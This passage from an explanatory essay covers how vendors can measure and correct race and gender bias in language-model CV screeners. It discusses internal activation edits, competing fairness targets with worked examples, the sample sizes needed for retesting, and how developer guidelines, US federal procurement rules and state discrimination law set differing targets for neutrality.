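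### Editing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop models from using race and gender at all. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared a model's average activations for texts about Black and White people, and treated the difference as a "direction" for race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. While the model was running, they moved each activation to a neutral point along both directions. For one direction, the edit is:

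new v = v − (v·u − b)u

Here *v* is the activation, *u* is the direction (scaled to a length of 1), *v·u* is the activation's position along it, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If those averages are 4 and −2, the midpoint is 1. An activation at 3.5 moves back by 2.5 and one at −2 moves forward by 3, which puts both at 1. The part of the activation at right angles to the direction stays the same, so the model should still be able to use an applicant's experience.

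In the four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using artificial scenarios, but the edit also worked on real CVs. It even worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as Howard's or Georgetown's. The general description was helpful here because the same internal representation of race seems to have affected how the models reacted to both names and colleges.

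The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B but by 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. An imprecise edit might also change which applicants seem competent to the model. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that strengthening or weakening an internal direction for expertise changed how often models hired people, although it found no significant gap between demographic groups.

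A vendor also needs access to the model's internal workings to make this edit, so it can't edit a model that it only rents through another company's website or programming interface. Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two genders, so their results don't show that the same method would remove a bias against older applicants, the subject of the largest claim against Workday.

### Choosing a target for the screener

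Correcting the CV screener starts with finding the cause of its gap of 18 percentage points. Suppose the auditors swap names between CVs and find that names account for 12 points, while group A's more confident writing style accounts for the other 6. The vendor then needs a target. It could aim for equal treatment, so that two CVs that differ only in the name get the same answer, or for equal selection rates, so that the screener recommends the same share of each group.

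The two targets are compatible when both groups have the same qualifications and the screener considers nothing else. They can conflict when qualifications differ. Suppose a job requires a licence that 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A hold, but only 500 of 1,000 from group B. The employer has room to interview 880 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a licence | 600 | 500 |
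| Recommended under equal treatment | 480 (80% of licence holders) | 400 (80% of licence holders) |
| Recommended under equal selection rates | 440 (73% of licence holders) | 440 (88% of licence holders) |

Under equal treatment, a name never changes a decision, but group A's selection rate is 48 per cent and group B's is 40. Equal rates close that gap, but a licence holder from group A then has a worse chance than an otherwise identical one from group B. If the screener treats people with the same qualification alike, the gap between the groups is:

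Gap = (sA − sB) × (r1 − r0)

The first bracket is the difference between the two groups in the share of people who hold a licence. The second is the difference in recommendation rates between people with and without a licence. Here the gap is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 percentage points. It disappears only if the same share of each group holds a licence or if having a licence doesn't affect the screener's recommendations.

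Tests with matched CVs can't settle which target is right. *PopResume* (2026) criticises these tests because putting a group's markers into a CV breaks the real connections between group membership and the rest of the document. A name swap can show that the screener ignores names, but not whether it is fair to reward confident writing.

The vendor therefore has to judge each cause separately. Names shouldn't affect any job application. Writing style shouldn't count for warehouse jobs, though it might for jobs that involve writing to customers. Suppose the vendor sets a target of less than 1 point for the gap due to names, and removes the effect of style for jobs that don't involve writing. It doesn't add points to group B's scores, because that would treat applicants differently according to their group.

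### Intervening, retesting and monitoring

The vendor might then compare an instruction against bias with an internal edit. These invented results show the gap due to names, in percentage points:

| Version | Original test | Reworded instructions | Another employer's job adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| Instruction against bias | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Internal edit | 2 | 2 | 3 |

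Judging by the original test alone, the vendor would choose the instruction, the only version that meets the target. But most of its benefit disappears when the wording or the employer changes. The internal edit is more dependable but still misses the target, so the vendor might combine it with hiding the names and test again.

The retests should use CVs that weren't used to design the correction. If the vendor also sells the model for tasks such as writing references and suggesting salaries, the retests should cover those too. They should also check for new gaps between other groups. The vendor also has to confirm that the screener still finds people who can do the job, because a screener that rejected everyone would show no gaps.

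Showing that a gap is small takes more evidence than discovering a large one. About 500 pairs of CVs are enough to detect a gap of 3 points, but detecting a gap of 1 point would take about 4,700. A vendor that reran its original test with 500 pairs and found no significant difference would therefore not have shown that it had met its target.

The work continues after release, because the developer may replace the underlying model. Gao and colleagues found that racial bias in hiring reversed between generations of models. If a vendor had added points to offset an old model's bias, the same adjustment could worsen a new model's bias. The internal edit doesn't favour either group, but engineers would have to find the directions again for the new model. Monitoring real decisions also requires data about applicants' groups, which many vendors may not have. Workday, for example, says the records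 it handed over contain no ages.

### Who decides what is neutral?

Anthropic and OpenAI already choose and publish targets for their own models, and can revise them. Anthropic has written a "constitution" that describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, and uses it in training. Anthropic says the document covers ethics and how Claude should treat the company, the businesses that build on its models and the people who use them. More specific guidelines, on matters such as medical advice, should never conflict with it. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told its models to take an objective point of view by default.

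Anthropic's target for political topics is even-handedness. Fortune (2025) reports that the company instructed Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view well enough that its supporters would accept the description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent for even-handedness in Anthropic's own evaluation.

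A high score on political questions is weak evidence of how a model treats job applicants. Political questions are also a small part of what people use the model for. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that 5.75 per cent of American conversations on its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and that about 0.01 per cent asked whom or what to vote for.

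The US government sets a different target for models it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a destructive ideology, and includes under that heading both discrimination by race or sex and the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in a model's outputs. A federal buyer could therefore object both to a model that favours Black applicants and to a correction designed to produce equal numbers.

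The order also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless users ask for them or can readily see them. Because this rule concerns the developer's intention, not the model's, it would be hard to apply to a leaning the model picked up by accident, though the order's broader demand for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" might cover it.

Agencies apply the order mainly by asking vendors for information. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires new contracts to include the order's principles. Agencies must request basic documents about a model and can ask for more, including the results of the vendor's bias tests. They can also ask about changes made to comply with any other government's rules, which would include a state's. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance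 for letting vendors evaluate themselves. According to Digital Policy Alert, the guidance remains in force and will expire on 11 December 2027 unless the Office extends it.

Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected to a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government. One complaint concerned the phrase "unbiased AI principles". The final clause mostly drops that phrase and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

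The government can still test those models for bias, and contractors have seven days to report any change that materially increases it. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, but formal rulemaking has yet to follow, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The Pentagon has kept the original phrase. In *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, Harper (2026) describes a 20 October memo in which the Pentagon calls compliance with the White House's directives mandatory and supplies contract templates for the "Unbiased AI Principles".

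State discrimination laws such as Illinois's focus on how people are affected. Like the developers' documents and the federal rules, they rest on the assumption that someone can correct a model's leaning without knowing whether the model has a mind.

State and federal rules can still conflict over the correction. Suppose the vendor removes the effect of names but leaves the 6-point gap from writing style, even for warehouse jobs. A federal buyer would have little reason to object under the order, because the screener no longer reacts to race. Applicants in Illinois might still complain of a discriminatory effect. If the vendor instead raised group B's scores until the rates matched, the effect would disappear, but a federal buyer could call the adjustment ideological, and rejected applicants from group A could sue for disparate treatment. The procurement rules don't apply to a vendor that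 sells only to private employers. A vendor that also sells to federal agencies might prefer a single version that satisfies everyone, probably a screener that ignores both names and irrelevant differences in style.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest a citizens' assembly as a reasonable source of targets. A real assembly could give a target more legitimacy than a company's private decision, especially on policy questions where people reasonably disagree. But a majority vote is a risky way to decide how a model should treat a minority, since discrimination law exists partly to protect people from what majorities prefer. An assembly would be better suited to questions the law leaves open, such as how much polished writing should count for a job that involves little writing.
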